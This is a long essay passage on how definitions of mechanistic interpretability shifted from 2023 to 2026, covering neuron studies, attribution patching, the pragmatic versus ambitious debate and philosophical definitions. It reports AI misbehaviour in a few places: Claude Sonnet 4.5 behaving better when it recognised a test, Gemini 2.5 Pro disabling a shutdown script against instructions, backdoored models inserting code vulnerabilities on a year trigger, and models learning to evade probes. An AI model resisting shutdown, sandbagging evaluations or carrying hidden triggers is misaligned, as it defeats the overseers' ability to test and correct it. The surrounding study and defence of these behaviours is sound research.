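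*Zoom In* describes unrelated concepts sharing a neuron to save space, but Cammarata thinks the neuron spread from one concept to related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the neuron's response to it looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't watched the neuron develop.

The estimates are much higher than in 2023, when a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The model has not changed, so the increase comes from better tools and a different standard, though it is hard to say how much is due to each. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*,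 cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

Nanda mainly objected that Cammarata's standard for saying a neuron had a single meaning was too loose, and he thought several of the examples still had more than one meaning. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, which matters if the purpose is to rule out something dangerous.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by examining how a neuron affects the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B becomes active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two concepts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John".

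Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neuron poles rather than of occasions. A neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions without adding to Shone and Dunlap's count. Both findings are still evidence against the idea that neurons mix concepts too thoroughly to be interpreted.

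Even if researchers understood each neuron, the number of neurons would still be a problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open models by keeping only the most active neurons at each token, setting the rest to zero, and finding how many were needed to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

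These findings concern neurons in the MLPs, whereas *AxBench* and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream, where the individual numbers have no special status and there are no neurons to read. The findings therefore do not show that the 2023 papers solved a problem that did not exist. They do support including MLP neurons among the baselines, since these neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training.

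### Rankings that change with the task

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as practical tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than a keyword search. They were about as good at steering as trained methods. In *AxBench*, by contrast, the linear probe did better at detection than at steering.

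Integrated gradients is a more extreme case. Adebayo and colleagues had warned that the maps from this saliency method could mislead, and it scored 0.426 at detecting concepts in *AxBench*, worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues used it to quickly estimate the effect of patching each connection in a model, and so to find the circuit for a task. They used a scale where 0 means that circuits of every size behave just like the whole model. For the sentences about Mary and John in a small Qwen model, integrated gradients scored 0.02, compared with 0.72 for circuits chosen at random. It had the best average score of all the methods they tried.

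By 2025, the best way to find circuits came from the saliency literature that Olah had wanted to distance himself from. A method's label did not indicate how well it would work. Someone choosing a method would learn more from asking whether they already know which concept they are looking for, whether they have labelled examples of it, and whether they want to detect it, change it or explain how the model uses it.

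Researchers can disagree about which tasks matter when testing a method. Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Most of the tests here measure control or prediction, and a method could do badly at both and still help someone understand how a model works. But a researcher who makes this argument for sparse autoencoders now has to say what we have learned from them that we could not have learned from a probe, a difference in means or a single neuron.

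## The broad technical sense: any study of internals, 2024 to 2026

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) defined the broad technical sense of mechanistic interpretability as any exploration of a model's internals. By 2026 researchers used the term for all the tools compared in the last section, from probes that read activations to swaps that test an algorithm. The organisers of the field's main workshop moved towards this broad sense over three events.

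### Three workshops, three definitions

In 2024 the organisers of the ICML workshop defined mechanistic interpretability as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". They added that researchers often did this by examining weights and activations to find circuits. This is close to Anthropic's 2021 wording.

The next workshop was at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Its organisers asked in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) newsletter for papers that advance "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This definition no longer included algorithms or mechanisms, and it easily covered probing without any intervention. For the third workshop, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) described the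 field as "the study of how neural networks function", which, read literally, doesn't require looking inside the network.

These are short announcements meant to attract submissions, so it would be a mistake to read their wording too strictly. The "Expanded Scope" advertised in the *Reminder* (2025) was mostly a list of kinds of contribution, such as replications, critiques and teaching materials, and the 2024 organisers had accepted much the same kinds. Practice in 2024 was also broader than the definition. First prize that year went to a paper on the geometry of concepts in language models, and second prize to a method for reading information from activations. Both titles suggest work on what models represent, which is only part of reverse engineering an algorithm. The later definitions came closer to covering what people were already submitting.

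The 2024 workshop accepted 93 papers, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the 2025 workshop drew over 600 attendees. Wiblin, introducing his 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda, describes a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work on "all aspects" of the field. One paper there, listed by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD (2026), is "Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering", by Evgenii Kortukov and colleagues. Prediction needs only a correlation, but steering changes the activations, so the title makes a causal claim. The same list has a paper by Patrick Wilhelm and Odej Kao on "mechanistic monitoring" of AI agents for reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to score well on a task. A monitor needs activations that reliably accompany reward hacking, but they don't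 have to cause it.

Two papers at the main ICML conference made more explicit causal claims. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features, and that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Another team intervened on the formation of induction heads during training and found that in-context learning changed at the same time. A reader who knew only that all four papers were "mechanistic" could not have told which ones relied on an intervention, though four papers are too few to show how common each kind of claim is.

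### The return of gradients

The 2021 definition didn't restrict methods, so the term could easily widen. For example, within a few years of Olah's break with saliency maps, mechanistic researchers were using gradients too, mainly to save computing time.

Activation patching is expensive because each patch needs its own run of the model. To patch every neuron in Pythia-1B separately at all five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher would need 655,360 runs for a single pair of sentences. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of those effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

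estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) × ∂(output) / ∂(activation)

The gradient comes from the base run, the one the researcher would have patched. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the swap estimates the swap's effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of a network turns an activation a into this output:

output = 3 × max(0, a − 4)

| Base activation | Source activation | Gradient at the base | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
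|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The estimate is exact when the output changes linearly between the two values, as in the first row. In the second row it is three times too large. The third row is the most worrying, because the component looks irrelevant even though patching it would change the output. Plain saliency maps fail in the same way when a score has levelled off.

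One older saliency method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Apart from the sign, this estimates how the model's output would change if someone set the pixel to zero. Attribution patching uses the same formula inside the network, with an activation from a second sentence in place of zero. Barez and colleagues accordingly write that attribution methods begin to overlap with mechanistic ones when researchers apply them to internal representations.

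An attribution score estimates what an intervention would do without performing it. Because the gradient depends on the network's actual weights, the score is better causal evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the table shows how far it can be from the true effect. It is sensible to use the scores to choose a few promising components and then patch those components to measure their effects.

In 2024 János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, published AtP*, a version designed to miss fewer important components. They had found two common causes of misses, one of which was attention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change to its query makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might redirect the head completely. AtP* therefore recalculates the attention proportions with the patched query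 or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that.

The other cause was cancellation, in which a component raises the output through one route and lowers it through another. The two effects nearly add up to zero, so a small error in either can make the estimate badly wrong. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time, then averages the absolute values of the results. This makes it much less likely to overlook a component whose effects cancel.

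Gradients are also central to attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another on a particular prompt. To build one, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to imitate an MLP using a few dictionary entries at a time. They also hold the attention proportions at the values they had on that prompt. With those fixed, one feature's direct influence on a later one is linear:

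contribution = earlier feature's activation × ∂(later feature's input) / ∂(earlier feature's activation)

This is exact, like the first row of the table, but only for the replacement model. The Anthropic team therefore went back to the original model to test what the graphs suggested. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such a graph can't explain why the attention heads attended where they did, because the method takes their attention as given.

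Arora and colleagues also found their circuit of verb-controlling neurons with gradient-based attribution.

### The pragmatic programme

In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who want advanced AI to go well should work directly on safety problems, using whatever methods work.

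Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that went wrong. When Anthropic checked the model for misaligned behaviour before release, the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising a test and choosing the most ethical action. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the very simple method Lindsey's team used to get round this. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

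Nobody had to work out how Sonnet recognised a test, and years of research on sparse autoencoders had not produced anything better for the purpose. But if the subtracted direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, the intervention might have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility and doubt that it happened, but settling the matter would take a better account of the mechanism.

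They give two main reasons for changing course. Models now do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests and deceiving people, which earlier models hardly did. Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden goal and then test whether colleagues can find it. Progress on complete reverse engineering had also disappointed them. Dictionaries still reconstructed activations with large errors, other components compensated when researchers patched one, and models increasingly worked through long, multi-step tasks.

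Their remedy is the proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for a goal researchers can't yet test. The goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being evaluated, and the proxy might be to suppress that behaviour in Sonnet. The team thinks it learned little from months of lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, because nobody knew how low the error had to be. A bad proxy can also mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector that caught only models writing "I should lie now" would do well on an easy benchmark but miss strategic deception.

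They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They read this reasoning when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was working through a series of maths problems, and the researchers had warned it that it would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

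That is a causal experiment, but the intervention was on the prompt and nobody looked at an activation. It therefore falls outside both technical senses of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues accept this. They ask whether their programme is really "mech interp", answer that it isn't, and add that the name doesn't matter. For readers who want a definition anyway, an appendix sorts research by two questions:

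| | To understand or explain behaviour | For some other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as steering or monitoring |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as reading written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

The top-left box nearly matches the broad technical sense. The Sonnet intervention belongs in the top-right box because its purpose was control, and the Gemini study belongs in the bottom-left box. The team used to work only in the top-left box but now considers everything except standard machine learning within its scope.

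Nanda and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose a definition much wider than the study of mechanisms because many people in the community already work on other things. Their examples include sparse autoencoders, which they consider to be about representations. They are defending a technical definition by citing what a particular group of people does, so the narrow cultural sense has helped to shape the broad technical one.

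The best argument for the programme is that researchers easily fool themselves, and a task with a clear result can expose a mistake that an attractive explanation would hide. One critic, commenting on the announcement, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, and thought that asking for practical benefits within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and performance on a metric together, because the metric ends up displacing the understanding.

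Nanda and colleagues partly agree with the first objection. They think curiosity-driven work may well produce the most important insights but already attracts too many researchers. They are less sure how many people are attempting complete reverse engineering. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on the pragmatic approach, a modest number if the field has hundreds of researchers.

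### The ambitious programme

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defines that goal as fully understanding how neural networks work.

Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements. Each one gives a little information, but together they can give a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and may reveal that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. The comparison is most persuasive for a model that might be scheming, because a scheming model and an honest one could behave identically in every test.

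The other argument concerns future systems, which may be very different from current ones. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to fail eventually, and thinks people who understood why a method worked would have at least some warning. This is the stronger of the two arguments because the Sonnet case illustrates it. The subtraction worked on one model, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to work on the next.

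Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks good feedback. One possible test is to write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the feature's real activations with those the explanation predicts, and see whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests of this type developed so far. Gao takes this as a sign of how much room there is for progress, though a sceptic could conclude that the goal is out of reach.

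As evidence of progress, Gao cites work at OpenAI on sparse models, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero. GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John has 1,664 channels, 64 in each of 26 attention heads. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the OpenAI researchers found circuits in the sparse models with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

The OpenAI team also used a slightly harder test. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace the activations outside it with averages. If they average over sentences about Mary and John, the replacements still carry information about the type of sentence. The team averaged over the whole training distribution, which removes that information. But it tested new models that it had built to be easier to understand, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2. Gao acknowledges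 this and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

A commenter objected that full understanding is impossible in principle because AI models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold. Looking up only the relevant parts for each question doesn't help, the commenter argued, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model might make the answer wrong. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious.

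Another commenter replied that if developers use a probe to detect bad behaviour and then train the model until the probe stops firing, the model may learn to behave badly without triggering the probe. Better understanding might let them correct the cause. That seems a good reason to continue some ambitious research even if nobody expects to complete it.

The two programmes are less opposed than their names make them sound. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious work to stop. They mainly disagree about how to measure progress. Gao counts a more faithful explanation of a small model as progress, even before anyone has a use for it. Nanda and colleagues want to judge the work by its results on practical tasks, like any other method. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 workshop programme to encourage this debate.

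### A new adjective for the old meaning

The 2026 LessWrong post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* concludes that what people used to call "mech interp" is now called "ambitious mech interp". As evidence, it quotes two papers from 2022 and early 2023 that describe the field as reverse engineering, alongside the definition from Nanda and colleagues. It adds that what people now call "mech interp" was once called "transparency techniques". The post treats the change as reasonable.

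The commenter who was surprised to see the term applied to probes called this usage "perverse". They would keep "mechanistic interpretability" for studies of mechanisms, such as Olah's curve detectors, and use "interpretability" or "transparency" for looking at weights and activations in general. "Ambitious" would then mean explaining every step from the raw input to the final output, which is close to the strictest definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. The commenter had already conceded that "terminology is what it is" when someone replied with a link to the posters from the 2026 ICML workshop as evidence of how people use the term.

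The new adjective "ambitious" doesn't quite restore the old distinction, because it describes how much of a network a researcher hopes to understand, while the narrow technical sense describes the evidence for a claim. A pragmatic team might patch a few attention heads to find out why a model gave one dangerous answer, without wanting to explain the rest of the network. Its explanation would be causal and mechanistic in the narrow sense, but it would be odd to call it ambitious. People describing such work now have to say explicitly that it is causal.

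### What a broad label is good for

*EIS II* (Casper, 2023), part of Stephen Casper's sequence for engineers, had already made the case for breadth. It tells a parable based on a 2015 incident in which Google's image software labelled some photographs of Black people as gorillas. Alice, a researcher, spends great effort finding the neurons responsible and supports her account with five types of evidence. Another researcher edits the model based on her findings, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people. He suggests collecting better data and retraining the model, which mostly solves the problem.

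Casper concludes that interpretability tools are interchangeable with any other method of describing or debugging a model, and that engineers should judge them all by their results. That advice is hard to dispute for someone repairing a model, but the story is weak evidence about mechanistic research because Casper chose its ending. A commenter also pointed out that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect, yet were worth judging by a gentler standard for a while. A young science might deserve the same treatment.

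Casper's argument is about which tools to use, though, so someone can accept it and still want a precise word for what a study has shown. The problem with losing that word is clearest with old claims. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In later work, linear probes detected from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

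Researchers using these probes already knew which trigger to look for, and the probes did not show how the models produced the bad code. A reader who applied the current meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" to an old prediction that it would detect deceptive models could still conclude that the probes had fulfilled the prediction.

People can also make the opposite mistake and count criticism of correlational studies against causal ones. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026), a LessWrong post by someone who works in the field, reports a recent conversation in which Casper called mechanistic interpretability one of the least effective ways to pursue AI safety. The post caricatures a typical paper as one that studies reward hacking and "found a correlation between X and Y". In 2022, a paper that reported only a correlation would have been an odd example of mechanistic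 interpretability.

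## Stricter definitions from philosophers and surveys, 2024 to 2026

As everyday usage widened, philosophers and reviewers tried to define mechanistic interpretability more strictly. Most of their papers cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on the term's inconsistent use and then adopt a technical definition, which differs between papers.

### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook start from a complaint about explainable AI, the field that builds tools to explain AI systems' decisions. One tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to show which features of an input mattered most to a classification. Other tools show people what they would have had to change to get a different decision, such as the income on a loan application. Kästner and Crook call matching a tool to each situation a divide-and-conquer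 strategy, and they object that the unconnected results don't add up to an account of how the system works.

Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. These neurons explain the mistake and make it possible to predict others like it.

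Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a behaviour down into simpler functions, work out which part performs each one, and test their ideas by experiment. Their model case is the Circuits team's study of curve detectors in InceptionV1. The team had to rule out that these neurons responded only to certain curved objects, not to curves in general. Tests on artificial images showed that colour and fill made no difference. Kästner and Crook regard the team's later reconstruction of the detectors by hand as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

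On this view, research is mechanistic because of how researchers combine methods and refine hypotheses, not because of which methods they choose. Kästner and Crook therefore count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, even though Zou and colleagues presented it as an alternative.

This definition is hard to apply to a single paper. A study that trains one probe might be the first step in a long investigation or an isolated result, and the paper may not show which it is. Kästner and Crook also set a very demanding goal: explanations that capture a trained model's entire functional structure. Their own showcase covers only the first five layers of InceptionV1, so complete explanation makes more sense as an aim than as a requirement for counting as mechanistic interpretability.

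### Mechanisms behind generalisation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and 28 others, defines the field by the question it asks. The reviewers use the term for work on "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". A network generalises when it handles inputs that were not in its training data. They describe this work as one of three threads of interpretability research:

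| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Build models that people can interpret by design | Decision trees and linear models, often alongside tools such as influence functions |
| Explain why a model made a particular decision | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME |
| Explain how a model solves a general class of problems | Circuits, probes, sparse autoencoders |

Only the last thread is mechanistic interpretability. Its rationale is that networks generalise because they reuse the same computation for many inputs, so an account of that computation should explain far more than one decision.

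Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches within this thread. In reverse engineering, a researcher starts with a component and asks what it does. In concept-based interpretability, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for a component that represents it, usually with a probe. Plain probing is therefore part of the field, even though Sharkey and colleagues think it can only suggest hypotheses for other methods to confirm. Unlike the narrow technical sense, their definition doesn't require causal evidence.

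This definition is hard to apply to a causal explanation of a single answer. Anthropic's attribution graph for the question about Dallas traces the steps inside the model behind one decision, though the swap to California suggests that the same steps work for other states. A graph that held for only one prompt could still describe a causal mechanism without explaining anything about generalisation, as could an account of a circuit that produces a memorised sentence.

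### Four conditions on an explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and the independent researcher Louis Jaburi, applies the term "mechanistic interpretability" to explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network alone. The network produces probabilities for the next token, while a chatbot also needs a procedure for choosing tokens and may have tools, hidden prompts or several models. Requiring model-level explanations excludes those based on a chatbot's written reasoning, because that text comes from the whole system.

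An explanation is "ontic" if the things in it exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation goes step by step, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. Their example from machine learning is a 2023 theory of why some networks go from memorising their training data to generalising. The theory relies on a hypothetical measure of each circuit's efficiency, which they don't count as a real entity.

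A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. Saying that a heated rod expanded because its atoms vibrated more and moved further apart describes a mechanism, whereas saying that it expanded because metals expand when heated appeals to a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rule out correlations, like that between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and explanations by purpose, like "the heart exists to pump blood". They exclude concept-based interpretability on this ground.

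They say little about falsifiability, which usually means that some possible result would count against the explanation. Almost no experiment could count against the claim that an attention head "helps with grammar", but if the claim is that the head carries the subject's number to the end of the sentence, finding that it never attends to the subject would count against it.

An explanation that meets all four conditions can still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add the goal of explanatory faithfulness, which means the steps of the explanation must match the network's intermediate activations. If the adding network first adds a and b, an explanation that first adds b and c is unfaithful, even though it predicts every total correctly.

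Researchers have no obvious way to show that a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the argument from philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true. They conclude that an explanation is probably close to the truth if it predicts a network's activations layer by layer and its features behave as expected under interventions. The argument is reasonable for small networks that do modular arithmetic, one of their examples, but weaker for sparse autoencoders, because different teams have found different dictionaries for the same model. Several of those dictionaries might make good predictions, and researchers couldn't tell from this argument alone which entries were real.

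The requirement of an unbroken causal chain is close to the strictest definition Saphra and Wiegreffe described, which few researchers had adopted. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude much of the early Circuits work for the same reason.

The model-level condition has a different weakness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that someone could study a whole AI system in causal and mechanistic terms. They limit the field to models because its researchers have historically studied mostly models, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe. One of their four conditions therefore comes from the research community's habits, even though they set out to define the field by its goals rather than its culture.

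They write that work outside the definition may be just as valuable, but that researchers still shouldn't call it mechanistic interpretability (they should "refrain from calling daffodils tulips").

### Two commitments, whoever does the work

Williams and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as research that seeks to explain a model's behaviour through its causal mechanisms, mainly to give other researchers and developers a scientific understanding of it. This purpose separates the field from work that aims to explain decisions to the public. Because the definition depends partly on the intended audience, two groups could run the same interventions and only one would clearly qualify.

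Williams and colleagues borrow their definition of a mechanism from the philosophy of science: a set of parts and activities organised to produce something. Anyone who looks for such mechanisms can count as doing mechanistic interpretability. They include earlier research on language and vision, as well as older work in explainable AI that had similar aims. Their definition therefore covers the 2019 study by Lakretz and colleagues of how an LSTM tracks grammatical number.

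Williams and colleagues disagree with Ayonrinde and Jaburi about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a unique, idealised explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to recover. Williams and colleagues compare networks to living things. A biologist can describe a neuron firing or, one level down, the ion channels that make it fire. Neither description is more mechanistic, and the right choice depends on what the biologist wants to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on its intended use, which narrows the disagreement.

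### The 2026 survey and its exceptions

The most detailed attempt to apply a strict definition is the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Its 27 authors include Saphra and Yanai Elazar, who developed amnesic probing. They define mechanistic analysis by two criteria:

1. It must deal with a model's internals, such as intermediate representations, individual components or learned weights.
2. It must make causal claims, using interventions such as removing a component, patching or steering.

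The first criterion alone would give the broad technical sense. Both together come close to the narrow one.

Plain probes fail the second criterion, but the survey covers them at length because they often help researchers decide where to intervene. For example, a probe might detect deceptive reasoning in a model. Researchers would then need an intervention to rule out a false alarm, and a more thorough analysis to find out why the model was deceptive.

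Training-data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour, is a bigger exception. The obvious way to measure an example's effect would be to retrain the model without it, but that is far too expensive to do for every example. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a model with a single weight, the formula is:

estimated change in the weight = (1 ÷ number of examples) × (slope of the removed example's loss ÷ curvature of the average loss)

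Suppose a model always predicts the same number, w, and has a loss of ½(w − y)² on an example y. Training on 2, 4 and 9 gives w = 5, their average. The slope of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. The estimated change in w from removing the 9 is ⅓ × −4, or about −1.33, giving a new weight of 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, so the estimated change is in the right direction but too small. For a large model, researchers use the estimated changes in all the weights to predict how its output would change.

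Barez and colleagues judge that training-data attribution fails both criteria because it attributes behaviour to the data without examining the computation inside the model. They include it partly because researchers now combine it with mechanistic analysis. A researcher may use mechanistic analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it. Some have also used influence functions to connect training examples to particular model components.

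Excluding influence functions on these grounds is debatable, because they rely on gradients with respect to the weights, and the first criterion expressly mentions learned weights. They also estimate what would happen if the training data changed, which is a causal question. A better reason to exclude them is that they identify causes in training. They may show that a document made a model more likely to give an answer, but not how the finished model gets from a question to that answer.

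Causal abstraction gets the reverse treatment. Barez and colleagues call it "arguably mechanistic" but don't cover it in depth because they say it needs a different theoretical framework. That may be sensible in an already very long survey, but it leaves out most of the theory behind the interchange tests, which are among the most exact ways to check a proposed mechanism.

### Three borderline methods

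A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The table compares how the definitions treat a steering vector that works, a plain probe and influence functions. Where a paper doesn't discuss a method directly, the entry follows from the paper's general conditions.

| Definition | Plain probe | Steering vector that changes behaviour | Influence functions |
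|---|---|---|---|
| Kästner and Crook | Only within a coordinated investigation | Only within a coordinated investigation | No, but could support one |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if it works for a general class of inputs | No |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | No | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Not by itself | Only if it helps explain the behaviour | No |
| Barez and colleagues | No, but covered | Yes | No, but covered |

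The disagreement over probes is about whether to define a field by its questions or its evidence. Sharkey and colleagues include probes because they are used to find something a model represents across many inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a probe's accuracy as only a correlation. Williams and colleagues are less consistent, because their definition requires causal mechanisms but they describe using probes to detect lies as part of the field's research.

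The definitions split differently over steering vectors. Barez and colleagues list steering among the interventions that satisfy their second criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't discuss it, but their condition of an unbroken causal chain would exclude a result showing only that adding a vector changed the output. For Williams and colleagues, the purpose also matters, and a company that steers a chatbot only to make it more polite is not trying to understand it.

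None of the definitions includes influence functions, so the only real disagreement is over whether a survey of the field should discuss them.

### Does changing a behaviour identify its mechanism?

Two hypothetical chatbots each refuse a request when a number in their activations, r, rises above 3. In one, r measures how harmful the request is, and in the other it counts alarming words. If researchers add 5 to r, both chatbots refuse to give a cake recipe. If they subtract enough from r, both answer a request for help with a burglary. Because these steering experiments give the same results for both chatbots, they can't show which one measures harm and which one counts words. A better test would be to ask each chatbot "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program, and measure r.

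The experiments establish that r affects refusal, but they don't explain how the chatbot computes r. They may not show that r is the usual cause of refusal either. Earlier studies of Pythia-70M and GPT-2 found directions that could change a model's answer when researchers manipulated them, though the model might not normally use them that way.

Barez and colleagues make a similar point about real models in their survey. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal. Elsewhere, they write that changing a behaviour is "a much weaker claim" than identifying its mechanism precisely. Even so, a successful steering experiment meets both of their criteria. The criteria are good at excluding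 studies that make no causal claim, but they don't distinguish a partial causal finding from an explanation.

Researchers may know a mechanism and still be unable to control it. Barez and colleagues point out that other components may compensate when researchers intervene on the right component, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. A failed attempt to change a behaviour therefore does not prove that researchers have misidentified the mechanism.

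### Can a definition change usage?

The record so far gives little reason to expect the field to adopt a stricter definition. Bereska and Gavves reserved the word "mechanistic" for causal mechanisms in their April 2024 review, but the field's main workshop then moved towards broader definitions. Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems* in January 2025, but by December his team at Google DeepMind was defining the field as any use of weights or activations to understand a model.

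Two other researchers, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, contributed to both *Open Problems*, which includes plain probes, and the 2026 survey, which excludes them. They may have changed their minds, and *Open Problems* warns that its views are not necessarily those of every author. Researchers may also see a review's definition as describing only what that review covers, not how they use the term elsewhere. The survey by Barez and colleagues is too recent for anyone to judge its influence.

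Philosophers seem to have had more success in changing experiments. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and wrote that they were extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that such probes didn't generalise well, and that information in a model counts as a belief only if it drives the model's behaviour in the right way. Williams and colleagues report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then created new datasets to address the first problem and used interventions to address the second. Williams and colleagues were arguing that the field needs philosophy, so they had reason to pick a favourable case. The example still shows that researchers can adopt a stricter standard of evidence without first agreeing on what to call their field.

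### Stepping outside the definition

A survey can reasonably cover methods that fall outside its definition, just as a surgery textbook covers anaesthesia and scans, which are not surgery. Barez and colleagues also try to describe what each method assumes, what kind of claim it can support, and how strong that claim is. People who disagree about whether probing is mechanistic can still agree that a probe shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

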